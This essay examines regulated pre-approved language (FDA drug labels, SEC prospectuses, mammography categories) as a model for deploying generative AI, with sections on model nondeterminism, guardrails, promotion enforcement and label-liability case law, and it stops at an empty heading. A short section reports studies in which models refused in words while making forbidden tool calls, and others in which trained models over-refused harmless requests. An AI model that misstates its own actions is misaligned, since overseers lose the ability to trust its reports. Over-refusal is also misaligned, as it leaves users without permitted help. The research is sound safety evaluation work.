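# Regulated pre-approved language as a deployment model for generative AI

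## What it means to control language in advance

Pre-approved language is wording, or a set of permitted statements, that an authorised person or body has accepted before anyone uses it. Governments and professions rely on it where a wrong statement can injure or ruin someone, such as in dosing instructions for doctors, documents that companies give to investors, and radiology reports. Developers of generative AI now want similar control over systems that talk to patients, bank customers and debtors. Unlike the text of a printed document, a language model's answers cannot all be reviewed beforehand, because the model composes a new one each time someone asks it something.

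### How a model produces an answer

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model should always pick the most probable token, and above zero it can pick less probable ones. With only two plausible tokens at each of twenty steps, a model could produce 2<sup>20</sup> different sentences, or just over a million.

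*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this variation by giving two small models identical prompts repeatedly. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. At zero, where theory predicts no variation, about 24% of one model's runs and 9% of the other's still produced distinct text. The AI company Thinking Machines examined the variation at temperature zero in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to a second-hand account, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, its researchers sent one large model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens before diverging. The account attributes the differences to rounding. A provider's computers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and a different batch size changes the order in which the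 machine adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded result.

Different wording can carry the same content, but it doesn't always. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that each token constrains the ones after it, so an early random choice can lead the model to contradict an answer it gave earlier.

Even if engineers remove the randomness, the reviewer's job becomes only a little easier. A perfectly repeatable model still answers questions that no reviewer thought of, and people can phrase the same question in endless ways. In the repeat-run experiment, altering the prompts at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for the more variable model. The open-ended set of questions, more than randomness, prevents reviewers from reading every possible output.

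Developers commonly add two things to a bare model. One is retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model better information but does not change how it writes, and it can still misstate a passage or omit its most important qualification.

The other addition is a guardrail, software that checks, blocks or replaces a model's input or output. *guardscope* (2026) lists several designs. NeMo Guardrails lets a developer write a sequence of checks around each call to the model; Llama Guard is itself a model that classifies text; Presidio finds and redacts sensitive data. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a function *F*(*u*, *w*) that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w* and returns 1 to block the output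 or 0 to let it through. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output that the model produces, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. Such a guard is useless because of over-refusal, a system's refusal to give an answer or take an action that its rules allow. A vendor that claims its guardrail stops all bad answers therefore also needs to report how many good answers it stops before the claim is of much use.

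### Three regimes that already do this

A pharmaceutical company uses drug labelling mainly to inform the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribe and dispense its product. The concern is physical harm from a wrong dose, a dangerous combination of drugs, or a drug given to a patient who should never have had it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the company's proposed labelling.

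A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public describes the business and the offer to investors in a document called a prospectus. The harm here is financial, because people may buy securities they would have refused had they known the facts. The responsible agency in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Structured clinical reporting governs what one doctor tells another. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, reports to the referring physician, and a vague report can leave a cancer untreated or send a healthy woman for a biopsy. The American College of Radiology publishes a common vocabulary for these reports. Its *BI-RADS* page presents the vocabulary as a way to communicate results "clearly and consistently", with a final assessment and a recommendation.

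### Four questions for telling mechanisms apart

All three regimes control language in advance, and they do it so differently that the common name is a little misleading. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What does the rule fix: exact words, subjects that the text must cover, or categories from which the speaker must choose?
2. Who approves it?
3. When does approval happen, relative to the moment of use?
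4. What follows if someone departs from it?

Rules that control language in advance differ in what they fix. Federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, set the headings of a drug label and their order, but leave the company to draft the text beneath them. The mammography rules, also in the eCFR, fix the category by requiring a mammogram report's overall assessment to be one of a short list of phrases, such as "Benign" or "Suspicious". The same rules prescribe, sentence by sentence, what the patient's letter must say about breast density, but let radiologists word their own recommendations. A single document can combine several of these mechanisms, so it rarely helps to ask whether a document as a whole is "controlled".

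The meaning of "approved" varies most on the second question. The FDA approves the drug label itself, and its *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines* says the agency will not approve an application if it and the company cannot agree on the prescribing information. The SEC does not approve the merits of a prospectus. Its *Filing Review Process* (2019) says that the SEC does not judge whether an investment suits anyone and that the company is responsible for accuracy. A radiologist chooses a category that a professional body defined. Federal regulation has since made these categories compulsory for mammograms, but no agency reads the particular report before it goes out.

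To prevent confusion about approval, the SEC requires the cover of a prospectus to state that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and that saying otherwise is a criminal offence (Deloitte's *Subpart 229.500* reprints the rule). Chatbot buyers get no such statement. When a vendor advertises "approved language", it might be offering any of three very different assurances: that a regulator agreed with the content, that a regulator raised no objection, or that the words come from somebody's list.

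Timing matters because facts change between approval and use. The FDA approves a drug's label before the drug reaches the market, and the text then stands until someone revises it. A company may not sell its securities until the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, becomes effective, so the review happens close to the sale. A radiologist may apply a mammogram category that is decades older than the image. Each use requires a new choice of language, made after the wording is set.

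Departing from the required wording can lead to anything from a refused application to a criminal charge. For example, a mammography facility needs an FDA certificate to operate lawfully, and to get one it has to meet quality standards that include the wording of its reports. A rule with no consequence may still be useful as a style guide, but it gives the person receiving the message little protection.

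### Rigidity, workaround and enforcement

The four questions cover a mechanism's design, and three tests cover how it works in practice. *Rigidity* is the failure of controlled language to fit a case or keep up with new facts. A *workaround* is a practice that defeats a rule's purpose while technically complying with it or moving outside its scope. *Enforcement* is what an authority actually does when someone departs from the rule, which may be to punish, to tolerate or to do nothing.

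Rigidity and workarounds need different fixes. Rigid rules do harm when people follow them, so stricter enforcement makes the harm worse. A workaround may break no rule, which leaves an inspector nothing to find. If a rule covers only printed brochures, for example, a salesman can move his exaggerated promises to a phone call, and the customer is no safer even though every brochure complies.

Regulators can make required wording less rigid by permitting alternatives, as the FDA does for mammogram reports. The FDA requires the category phrases verbatim, but according to the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ*, updated in September 2024, it has generally tolerated similar terms that keep the meaning intact. A table lists the accepted equivalents, such as "Benign Finding" for "Benign", and any phrase outside it breaks the rule. Amendments that took effect that same month added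 to the regulations a category for mammograms that confirm the position of a tissue marker. Radiologists were already using this category widely under an alternative standard that the FDA had permitted since 2003. Software that matches strings probably couldn't allow similar terms unless somebody wrote the table of equivalents into it.

### Words and actions

The discussion so far concerns what somebody says, but many AI systems also act through tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out, such as opening a patient's record or sending a payment. Researchers have found that a model that declines to discuss a forbidden act will often still perform it.

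In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models of the time mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and tried to talk them into misusing the tools. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while issuing calls to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings. Even when instructed to verify authorisation before calling any tool, the models refused in words but made a forbidden call in 219 runs, and each model did so at least once. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information but did not reduce how often the models attempted the calls.

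Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the mismatch in five open-weight models. They posed each harmful request once in plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Some of that gap may come from phrasing, because only the prompts with tools available named particular tools. This doubt does not apply to the result of Cartagena and Teixeira, who found the refusal and the forbidden call in a single run and also tested prompts that named no tool. Both teams used deliberately harmful requests, so their rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would encounter the problem. Their results do show that a transcript full of proper refusals is weak evidence of what a system did.

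Training a model on text can also affect its actions, though unevenly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then tested whether they still called a retrieval tool. For three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusal carried over to tool calls and left the tested benign behaviour intact. Two other models over-refused and stopped calling the tool for harmless requests as well. Approving sentences is therefore not enough to control actions, and a deployer who wants that control has to check the tool call itself.

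### Approving a text and approving a system

A system that takes no actions and can utter only approved sentences can still say something unlawful, because a sentence may be proper in one situation and unlawful in another. Thailand's Debt Collection Act, for example, forbids collectors to reveal a debt when somebody else takes the call. "You owe 4,000 baht" is a required disclosure when the debtor answers the phone and a violation when her brother does. A policy defined as a set of forbidden outputs cannot distinguish these cases, since the output is the same in both calls.

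*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent built for this setting. The agent picks sentences from a catalogue, the finite set that the creditor has approved, and generates no spoken wording of its own. A compliance officer can read the whole catalogue but can't check in advance every choice the agent will make from it. The model passed 15 of 43 scripted test calls before special training and 40 after it. In the three calls it still failed, it used only sentences from the catalogue.

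A regulator can approve a text by reading all of it, but can approve the system that produces or selects the text only by testing it on samples, which leaves some cases untested. Regulators already face this limit when they approve people. The mammography rules prescribe a list of categories, and they also require the interpreting physician to hold a licence, to have read at least 240 examinations under supervision within a six-month period before working alone, and to read at least 960 in every 24 months thereafter. The list keeps the physician from writing something unintelligible, while the training and caseload are meant to make it likely that the physician picks the right phrase from the list.

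## Drug labels as approved reference text

The drug label that regulators and companies argue over is the prescribing information, a technical document that can run to dozens of pages, not the sticker on the bottle. This document is a good example of reference text, an approved document that people use to judge other statements, even ones that do not repeat it.

### How the text comes to be approved

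The company writes the first draft and submits it with its application to sell the drug. The submission also includes the packaging, the container label and any patient leaflet the FDA requires, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a handbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals. FDA physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists check the draft against the trial results and return it with changes marked, and the company replies with counterproposals. The two sides may disagree about whether the drug is for every adult with the disease or only for those for whom an earlier treatment failed, or whether a risk belongs in the boxed warning at the top. Once they agree, the FDA attaches the final text to its approval letter.

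The wording matters this much because the FDA evaluates a drug only under the conditions in its proposed labelling. The agency judges whether, under those conditions, the drug is safe and effective and its benefits outweigh its risks (FDA, 2018, *Medical Product Communications That Are Consistent With the FDA-Required Labeling*). Approval therefore doesn't establish that the drug is safe or effective at a higher dose or in a younger patient than the labelling specifies.

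Two federal regulations control what goes into a drug label. The general regulation, 21 CFR 201.56, requires the company to rely on human data whenever possible and to correct the label when new information makes it inaccurate. It also forbids "implied claims or suggestions of drug use" without adequate evidence (*Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin*, Code of Federal Regulations). The more detailed regulation, 21 CFR 201.57, sets the sections and their order. The present layout dates from FDA's 2006 rule, *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug*, which the agency proposed in December 2000.

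A label in this layout opens with "Highlights", a summary of about half a page, followed by a table of contents and the full text. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2017), the full text begins with any boxed warning and then covers, in order:

- indications (the uses the FDA has approved), dosage, and the forms and strengths available
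- contraindications (situations in which nobody should take the drug), warnings and precautions, adverse reactions, and interactions with other drugs
- use in specific populations, such as pregnant women and children, then abuse and dependence, and overdose
- the drug's chemical description, its pharmacology, animal toxicology and clinical studies
- references, storage and supply, and what the doctor should tell the patient.

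The regulation also sets a standard of evidence for the most important headings. An indication needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, normally from well-controlled trials. A contraindication must rest on a known hazard, not a theoretical one. By design, a warning needs much less evidence than a claim of benefit. The company must add one once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a harm, even if nobody has proved it.

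Only a few sentences are required. For example, every Highlights section must include a statement that it leaves out some of the information needed to use the drug safely.

Europe fixes more of the wording. The European Medicines Agency publishes templates for the summary of product characteristics, which doctors read, and for the patient's leaflet. The company selects or deletes the phrases in angle brackets, fills in the blanks marked by curly brackets, and leaves the rest as printed. Every leaflet therefore has the same instruction to keep the medicine out of the sight and reach of children. The templates also define ordinary adjectives by frequency. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and a "rare" one affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The leaflet gives a figure beside the word because few patients would guess that "common" can mean 1 in 100.

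### A reference, not a script

A company's website, brochures and sales staff can make statements that appear nowhere in the label. The FDA accepts this, because the label is "not intended to exhaustively address all that is known" about a product, as FDA puts it. What the agency asks is that the statement be consistent with the label. Its guidance, which is not legally binding, sets out three factors:

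1. *Conflict with the label.* Does the statement concern a different disease or different patients, or contradict the label's dose, limits or directions?
2. *Added harm.* Would using the drug as the statement suggests increase the potential for harm, compared with what the label reflects?
3. *Adequate directions.* Does the label contain enough information to use the drug safely and effectively in the way the statement suggests?

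A statement that fails on any one of these is inconsistent with the label.

Velotensin, an invented drug, is an extended-release tablet that adults with high blood pressure swallow once a day. Its label includes trial results at twelve weeks but nothing about crushing the tablets.

Suppose the company advertises that "Velotensin lowers blood pressure by the second week" and has a sound controlled trial to support it. The two-week figure is not in the label, but the claim passes. It concerns the approved disease, patients and dose, so it does not conflict with the label. It also doesn't change how anyone takes the drug, so it adds no harm and the existing directions still suffice. The FDA's guidance gives a very similar example, in which a company reports that its antidepressant has an effect at two weeks.

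Suppose a brochure suggests that "patients who have trouble swallowing can crush Velotensin into yoghurt". This doesn't conflict with the label either, since the label doesn't mention crushing. But crushing an extended-release tablet can release a whole day's dose at once, and a sudden fall in blood pressure can make an elderly patient faint. The claim therefore fails the test for added harm, and it also fails the test for adequate directions because the label has no instructions for taking the drug this way.

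Software that only searched the brochure for contradictions with the label would miss the crushing claim. The FDA illustrates the same problem with two arthritis drugs for dogs. The old drug's label calls for a gap before switching to another drug, but the new drug's label doesn't mention switching. If the new drug's maker suggests an immediate switch, it puts the dog at risk without contradicting its own label.

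A claim that is consistent with a drug's label can still be false or misleading. In another of the FDA's examples, a company tests its asthma drug and a competitor's against placebo in one trial. Both work, but the company's drug has slightly better results, so the company advertises it as superior. The claim is consistent with the label because it concerns the approved patients and dose, but it is misleading because the trial was not designed to compare the two drugs with each other. The FDA does not require as much evidence for such claims as it does for approval, but it expects the study behind a claim to be able to support it.

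### Prescribing and talking off-label

The label restricts the company much more than the doctor. A US doctor may generally prescribe an approved drug for a disease, patient or dose outside the label, which is called off-label prescribing. This may be most common when no treatment is proven or the patient has already tried every approved treatment, according to FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025).

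Off-label prescribing is common, and much of it rests on weak evidence. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for 160 widely used drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) had better data, because doctors in the Quebec network it studied recorded the reason for every prescription. About 12% of roughly 151,000 new prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence.

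Eguale and colleagues also found that patients who took a drug off-label without strong evidence had adverse events at about one and a half times the rate of patients who took drugs as labelled. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for labelled use. The study was observational, and patients who receive unusual prescriptions may be sicker to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that the label is a proxy for the evidence, and that off-label use is dangerous mainly when there is no other evidence to rely on. Prescribing off-label can make up for the label's rigidity when a good trial supports it, but doing so on a hunch takes the patient outside the protection that the approval process was meant to give.

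Companies have less freedom, because a company's claims about a drug can help establish the drug's "intended use" in law. If a company promotes a blood pressure drug for migraine, the FDA can consider migraine an intended use. The drug is then "misbranded", because its label has no directions for treating migraine, and shipping it across state lines is illegal.

The FDA leaves companies two main ways to talk to doctors about unapproved uses. The first is to answer a doctor's unprompted question. Under draft guidance from 2011, the company should reply only to the person who asked, confine itself to the question, and leave the answer to medical staff rather than the sales force. The second is to send doctors published research on the company's own initiative, which the January 2025 guidance covers. If the company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the mailing, by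 itself, as evidence of a new intended use.

Under the recommendations, the studies must be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, supply the label, and describe the serious risks relevant to that use. It should also cite sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion and identify any authors it paid. It should keep this material separate from its advertising, on web pages that its promotional pages don't link to directly, in separate emails, and in a separate part of its conference booth. The January 2025 text is marked "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office was still reviewing some of its paperwork provisions.

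The FDA uses a case from cardiology to show the danger of relying on plausible but untested uses. Doctors widely believed that using drugs to suppress minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a controlled trial, patients who took the drugs died at two and a half times the rate of those who did not.

### From billion-dollar settlements to letters

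The largest penalties have been for promoting drugs off-label. In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, which the US Justice Department called its largest health-care fraud settlement up to then. A Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony over the painkiller Bextra, which its sales staff had promoted for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns. Criminal penalties made up $1.3 billion of the total. The other $1 billion settled civil claims over Bextra and other drugs, including allegations that the company had paid kickbacks to doctors.

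In July 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours and agreed to pay $3 billion. Two of the charges were for promoting antidepressants for uses the FDA had never approved: Paxil for patients under 18, and Wellbutrin for weight loss and sexual dysfunction. The third was for failing to report safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had helped to publish an article that presented a failed trial of Paxil in adolescents as a success. Companies can influence what gets published, which is a serious weakness in any rule that lets them hand out published research.

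Both cases took years to build, and companies have since challenged the limits on truthful off-label promotion on free-speech grounds. For ordinary advertising, the FDA mostly sends letters. In an untitled letter, it alleges a violation and asks the company to stop. In a warning letter, which is for more serious violations, it threatens further action. Neither imposes a fine. The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion sent only five letters in each of 2023 and 2024, according to Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025). On 9 September 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum on drug advertising, and the FDA announced a crackdown.

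The law firm Covington counts the letters. The figures below come from its *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026) and from two issues of its quarterly *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (both 2026), covering January to March and April to June.

| Period | Untitled letters on drug promotion | Warning letters on drug promotion |
|---|---|---|
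| January–March 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| April–June 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| July–September 2025 | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| October–December 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| January–March 2026 | 9 | 1 |
| April–June 2026 | 10 | 0 |

The September surge was exceptional, but the FDA did not go back to its old pace. It had sent 21 untitled letters in 2026 by late July and was still sending them in the autumn. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* describes one about a television interview in which the gymnast Simone Biles, a spokesperson for Arcutis, discussed a skin drug's benefits but not its risks. These totals exclude a separate campaign against online sellers of weight-loss drugs, who received 30 warning letters by early March 2026 and another 25 in mid-June, according to Epstein Becker Green's *At the Half No Free Kicks in FDA’s 2026 Enforcement* (2026).

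The same faults recur. Companies leave out a serious risk or give it less prominence than the benefits. They describe the approved use too broadly. According to the FDA, Pfizer did this when its Facebook advertisements mentioned "certain" T-cell lymphomas without naming the subtypes in the label. Companies also draw firm conclusions from exploratory data. Television advertisements often show distracting pictures during the list of side effects, or fail to present the list in speech and on-screen text at the same time. The rules apply even to background images for Microsoft Teams calls. One letter concerned images that promoted a cancer drug without mentioning its risks.

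It is hard to tell whether the letters change much. The drug company BeOne received one in December 2025, another in January 2026 and a third that May, the last two about the same leukaemia drug. Sprout Pharmaceuticals received a warning letter in 2025 over a post by its chief executive, five years after the FDA had warned it about similar promotion. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, suspect that the agency is now filling a quota and that sending so many letters has weakened their effect. They point to a complaint about an inhaler video whose reference number suggests the video had been in use since 2022. If so, a misleading advertisement can run for about four years before anyone objects, which is a weakness of checking statements against a reference only after publication.

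### How true sentences mislead

In April 2026 the FDA wrote to Incyte about the website for Niktimvo, a drug for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body. The site reported that "75% of people (59 out of 79) experienced a response". The figure was correct, but according to Covington's summary of the letter, all 59 had only partial responses. A patient reading it could easily suppose that many of them got rid of the disease. The page defined partial and complete responses, but the FDA decided that the definitions did not correct that impression.

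The website also promised "fast and lasting responses", but the median response lasted 1.9 months before the patient's disease progressed or the patient died or started another treatment. The approved label reports that 60% of responders kept their response for at least twelve months. The FDA objected that this figure excludes patients whose disease progressed, so it could not support the website's claim. A company can therefore take a number from the approved text and still mislead people, because the surrounding words affect how readers interpret it.

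Lawyers call this overall message the net impression. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* explains that this is an old standard, covering pictures, music, pacing and the order of the material as well as the words. A television advertisement for BeOne's leukaemia drug Brukinsa shows a worried woman at a narrow bridge, and later shows her smiling on a mountaintop while a voice invites viewers to "See your future clearly again." No sentence in the advertisement states that the drug improves patients' quality of life, but the FDA objected that the story as a whole suggests it does, and that the trials had not established this.

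Companies often respond to this problem by adding a disclaimer, and the FDA often rejects it, sometimes because people won't notice it. Videos for the cancer drug Photofrin showed the full approved uses and the serious warnings together in small type for about five seconds, and the website for the opioid-withdrawal drug Lucemyra hid its safety information under a heading that visitors had to click.

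A disclaimer can also fail when everybody reads it. Taiho's website for the cancer drug Lytgobi showed survival graphs from a trial in which every patient received the drug. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the drug extended their lives. Taiho warned on the site that the results "may not be interpretable", but displaying them still encouraged doctors to draw conclusions from them. A disclosure can help readers understand the limits of a sound study, but it can't make an unsound claim acceptable, because the company still lacks the evidence readers need. FDA takes the same view in its 2018 guidance and recommends changing the claim.

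The FDA can take this too far. Levy and Koblitz criticise the agency's July 2026 letter about emails to health professionals for Beyfortus, an antibody that protects babies from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The emails referred to "RSV disease", while the approved use is preventing RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. But the emails also gave the approved use in full, so a paediatrician is unlikely to misunderstand, and this complaint seems much weaker than the one about Niktimvo. Because net impression is a matter of judgement, it is harder to evade than a list of forbidden phrases, but also harder to predict.

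### What a label would require of a chatbot

A developer could write a similar reference for a medical chatbot, setting out which questions it may answer, for whom, and on what evidence. This document would be closer to a label than a brochure only if someone other than the developer could reject it. The negotiation over a drug label works because the company can't sell the drug until the FDA agrees to the text.

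The developer would then need to test answers for added harm and adequate directions, as well as for conflict with the approved documents. A guardrail that checks only for conflict would let through the advice to crush Velotensin into yoghurt. To catch that advice, the guardrail would need either information about extended-release tablets that is not in the label or a rule that blocks any claim the label doesn't address. Such a rule would also block the harmless claim about the second week.

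The developer would also have to check whole conversations. A chatbot might mention a drug's risks once and then spend ten replies on its benefits, even if every reply is accurate. Checking each reply separately would miss this imbalance, and ending each one with advice to consult a doctor would not correct it.

A drug company must send the FDA a copy of each promotional piece when it first uses it, and one of the complaints about the Lucemyra website was that the company behind it had not done so. If a company's own chatbot writes a new answer for every visitor, it isn't obvious what the company would send. The allowance for unprompted questions is also hard to apply. A doctor who types in a question about an unapproved use has asked for the information, but if the chatbot suggested that question as a button to click, the company prompted it.

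Little is publicly known about how drug companies use AI in promotion. The trade publication Digiday reported in 2024 that Pfizer's marketing staff had a generative AI system called Charlie to help them draft and review material. That use fits existing practice fairly well. The FDA recommends that qualified medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material before release, which they can do whether a person or a model wrote the draft. None of the FDA's objections described here depends on who or what wrote the text.

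## Changing approved text and answering for it when it is out of date

An approved drug label reflects what the FDA and the company knew when they agreed on it. Doctors then prescribe the drug to far more people than took part in the trials, and some of those patients have reactions that the trials missed. Somebody then has to update the label, and if nobody does, an injured patient may sue. In US courts, whether the company must pay for an outdated warning depends largely on whether it could have changed the warning itself.

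### Three routes for changing a drug label

The federal rule on changes is 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. An NDA is a new drug application, the file on which the FDA approved the drug, and a supplement is a request to amend it. Label changes take one of three routes.

| Route | When the company may use the new text | Label changes that take this route |
|---|---|---|
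| Prior approval | After the FDA approves the supplement | New uses, almost any change to the Highlights, and everything not listed below |
| "Changes being effected" | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | Adding or strengthening a warning, contraindication, adverse reaction or safety instruction on dosing; deleting an unsupported claim |
| Annual report | Immediately, with a report to the FDA afterwards | Editorial corrections, and changes to the drug's description or to how it is supplied, if strength and dosage form stay the same |

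Suppose the maker of Velotensin, the invented blood pressure tablet, receives credible reports that the drug makes elderly patients faint. It can add a warning to the full text and start using the revised version the day the FDA receives the supplement. If the company wants to add migraine to the approved uses, it has to wait for approval. If it starts selling bottles of 90 tablets as well as 30, it edits the supply section and mentions the edit in its next annual report.

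The FDA created three such routes for manufacturing changes in 1985. As it explained in 1999, a change with significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness needs review first, while a company can make a lesser change and notify the agency at the same time. For labels, a company can add a warning about a new danger at once but needs approval to claim a new benefit. This makes sense because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its own drug's dangers. It does have a legal reason, since a longer list of warnings is a defence against lawsuits. Too long a list can hide the warning that matters.

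A change made through the quick route must reflect "newly acquired information", which can include a new analysis of old data. Companies can't use this route to change the Highlights, the label's summary, unless the FDA specifically asks them to. A doctor who reads only the Highlights could therefore miss a warning already in the full text. The FDA can still reject the change after reviewing it. Under either supplement route, a company must promptly update its advertising to match the new label.

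### How far labels fall behind

Court records contain some of the best-documented delays. Metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, can cause tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. From 1985 the label mentioned the disorder, and the package insert said that treatment beyond 12 weeks "has not been evaluated and cannot be recommended". In 2004 the brand company obtained firmer wording, which said that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks. The FDA ordered a boxed warning in 2009, 24 years after the first mention. By then, studies had found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who took the drug for several years. That gap doesn't measure the delay exactly, because nobody can say exactly when the evidence became strong enough for a boxed warning. But the two women whose lawsuits reached the Supreme Court received their prescriptions in 2001 and 2002, when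 the label still had the weaker wording.

The regulator can also cause the delay. Wyeth, which made the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, applied to revise its label in 1981. The FDA suggested different warnings about injecting the drug into an artery in 1987, and Wyeth submitted a label that included them in 1988. The agency did not respond. In 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the old wording on this point, and in 1998 it approved the 1981 application.

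The problem extends well beyond these two drugs. *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels* finds that labels lag behind published research on efficacy, drug interactions, and how quickly particular groups of patients clear a drug from the body. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out that reference services such as UpToDate draw on labels, so a gap in a label can affect doctors who never read it.

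When a cancer drug's label is out of date, it usually omits a benefit. Oncologists follow the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose expert panels update them as evidence arrives, and *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer* reports that many off-label uses are part of standard care. *Off-label use of cancer therapies in women diagnosed with breast cancer*, a 2015 US study, found that 13.0% of the women received at least one cancer therapy off-label, most often vinorelbine. An earlier study had found 35%, but in a narrower range of patients and drugs. Neither figure measures how far labels lag behind the evidence, since an off-label prescription may simply have weak support. A prescription can also become off-label because the label changes, as happened when the FDA revoked approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer in November 2011.

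The labels of old drugs go out of date partly because companies earn little by updating them. To add a use, a company has to assemble the evidence and file a supplement, and once cheap generics are on the market, most of the extra sales go to its competitors. Generic makers can't make these updates themselves because the law requires their labels to match the brand's. If the brand company withdraws its product, generic makers are left copying a text that no company maintains.

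Congress addressed this last case in the MODERN Labeling Act of 2020. The Act lets the FDA start a label update and have generic makers adopt it when the brand company's approval has ended for reasons other than safety or effectiveness and no patent or exclusivity remains. It does not cover a drug whose brand company still holds the approval but has lost interest in the drug.

The FDA's Project Renewal can help with those. Outside oncologists and early-career scientists review the published evidence on an old cancer drug, and the agency uses their work to update the label with the company's cooperation. The first result, in December 2022, was a new label for capecitabine, which the FDA had approved in 1998. Among other changes, it added treatment after surgery for pancreatic cancer, a use that a large trial had supported in 2017. A new label for temozolomide, a brain tumour drug, followed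 in September 2023. Updating labels one drug at a time is slow, but the project shows that a regulator can start a revision without waiting for a company to see a profit in it.

### Who pays when the warning was too weak

An American injured by a drug can sue its maker in state court for failing to warn of the risk. The maker often replies that federal law *pre-empts*, or overrides, the state-law claim. It argues that a state jury should not be able to punish it for using a label the FDA approved.

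The Vermont jury had awarded Diana Levine, a professional musician, $7.4 million before a reduction for an earlier settlement. In April 2000, a physician assistant treating her migraine injected Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about gangrene from arterial injection but not specifically against IV push, even though using a drip almost eliminates the risk. Wyeth had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations.

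In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. Wyeth could have used the quick route to strengthen its warning, so federal law had not stopped it from doing what Vermont required. The Court described the manufacturer as responsible for the content of its label "at all times", and noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. A company could escape liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning, and Wyeth had none. The trial court found that neither the company nor the agency had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between IV push and a drip.

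*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) settled what counts as clear evidence. More than 500 people who had taken Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax sued over unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had proposed a warning in 2008, and the FDA had rejected it in 2009. But Merck's text referred to "stress fractures", a term usually used for minor cracks, so it was unclear whether the agency objected to the warning itself or only to its wording. The Supreme Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The rejection of a badly drafted warning therefore does not by itself protect a company.

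The U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result for generic drug makers in *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia after taking generic metoclopramide for years, and sued the companies that made it. Five of the nine justices ruled against them. A generic label must match the brand label, and the FDA took the view that generic makers could neither use the quick route to add their own warning nor write to doctors with substantial new warnings. The makers could have asked the FDA to take the matter up with the brand company, but the majority thought this was not enough. Its test was whether a company could "independently do" what state law required, and a company that needs a federal agency's special permission and assistance cannot.

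The majority admitted that the result "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. Their doctors had prescribed the brand-name drug, Reglan, and the pharmacists lawfully substituted a generic. If the pharmacists had dispensed Reglan, the women could have sued. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers use the quick route, which would probably have made them liable too. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

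### The weedkiller case

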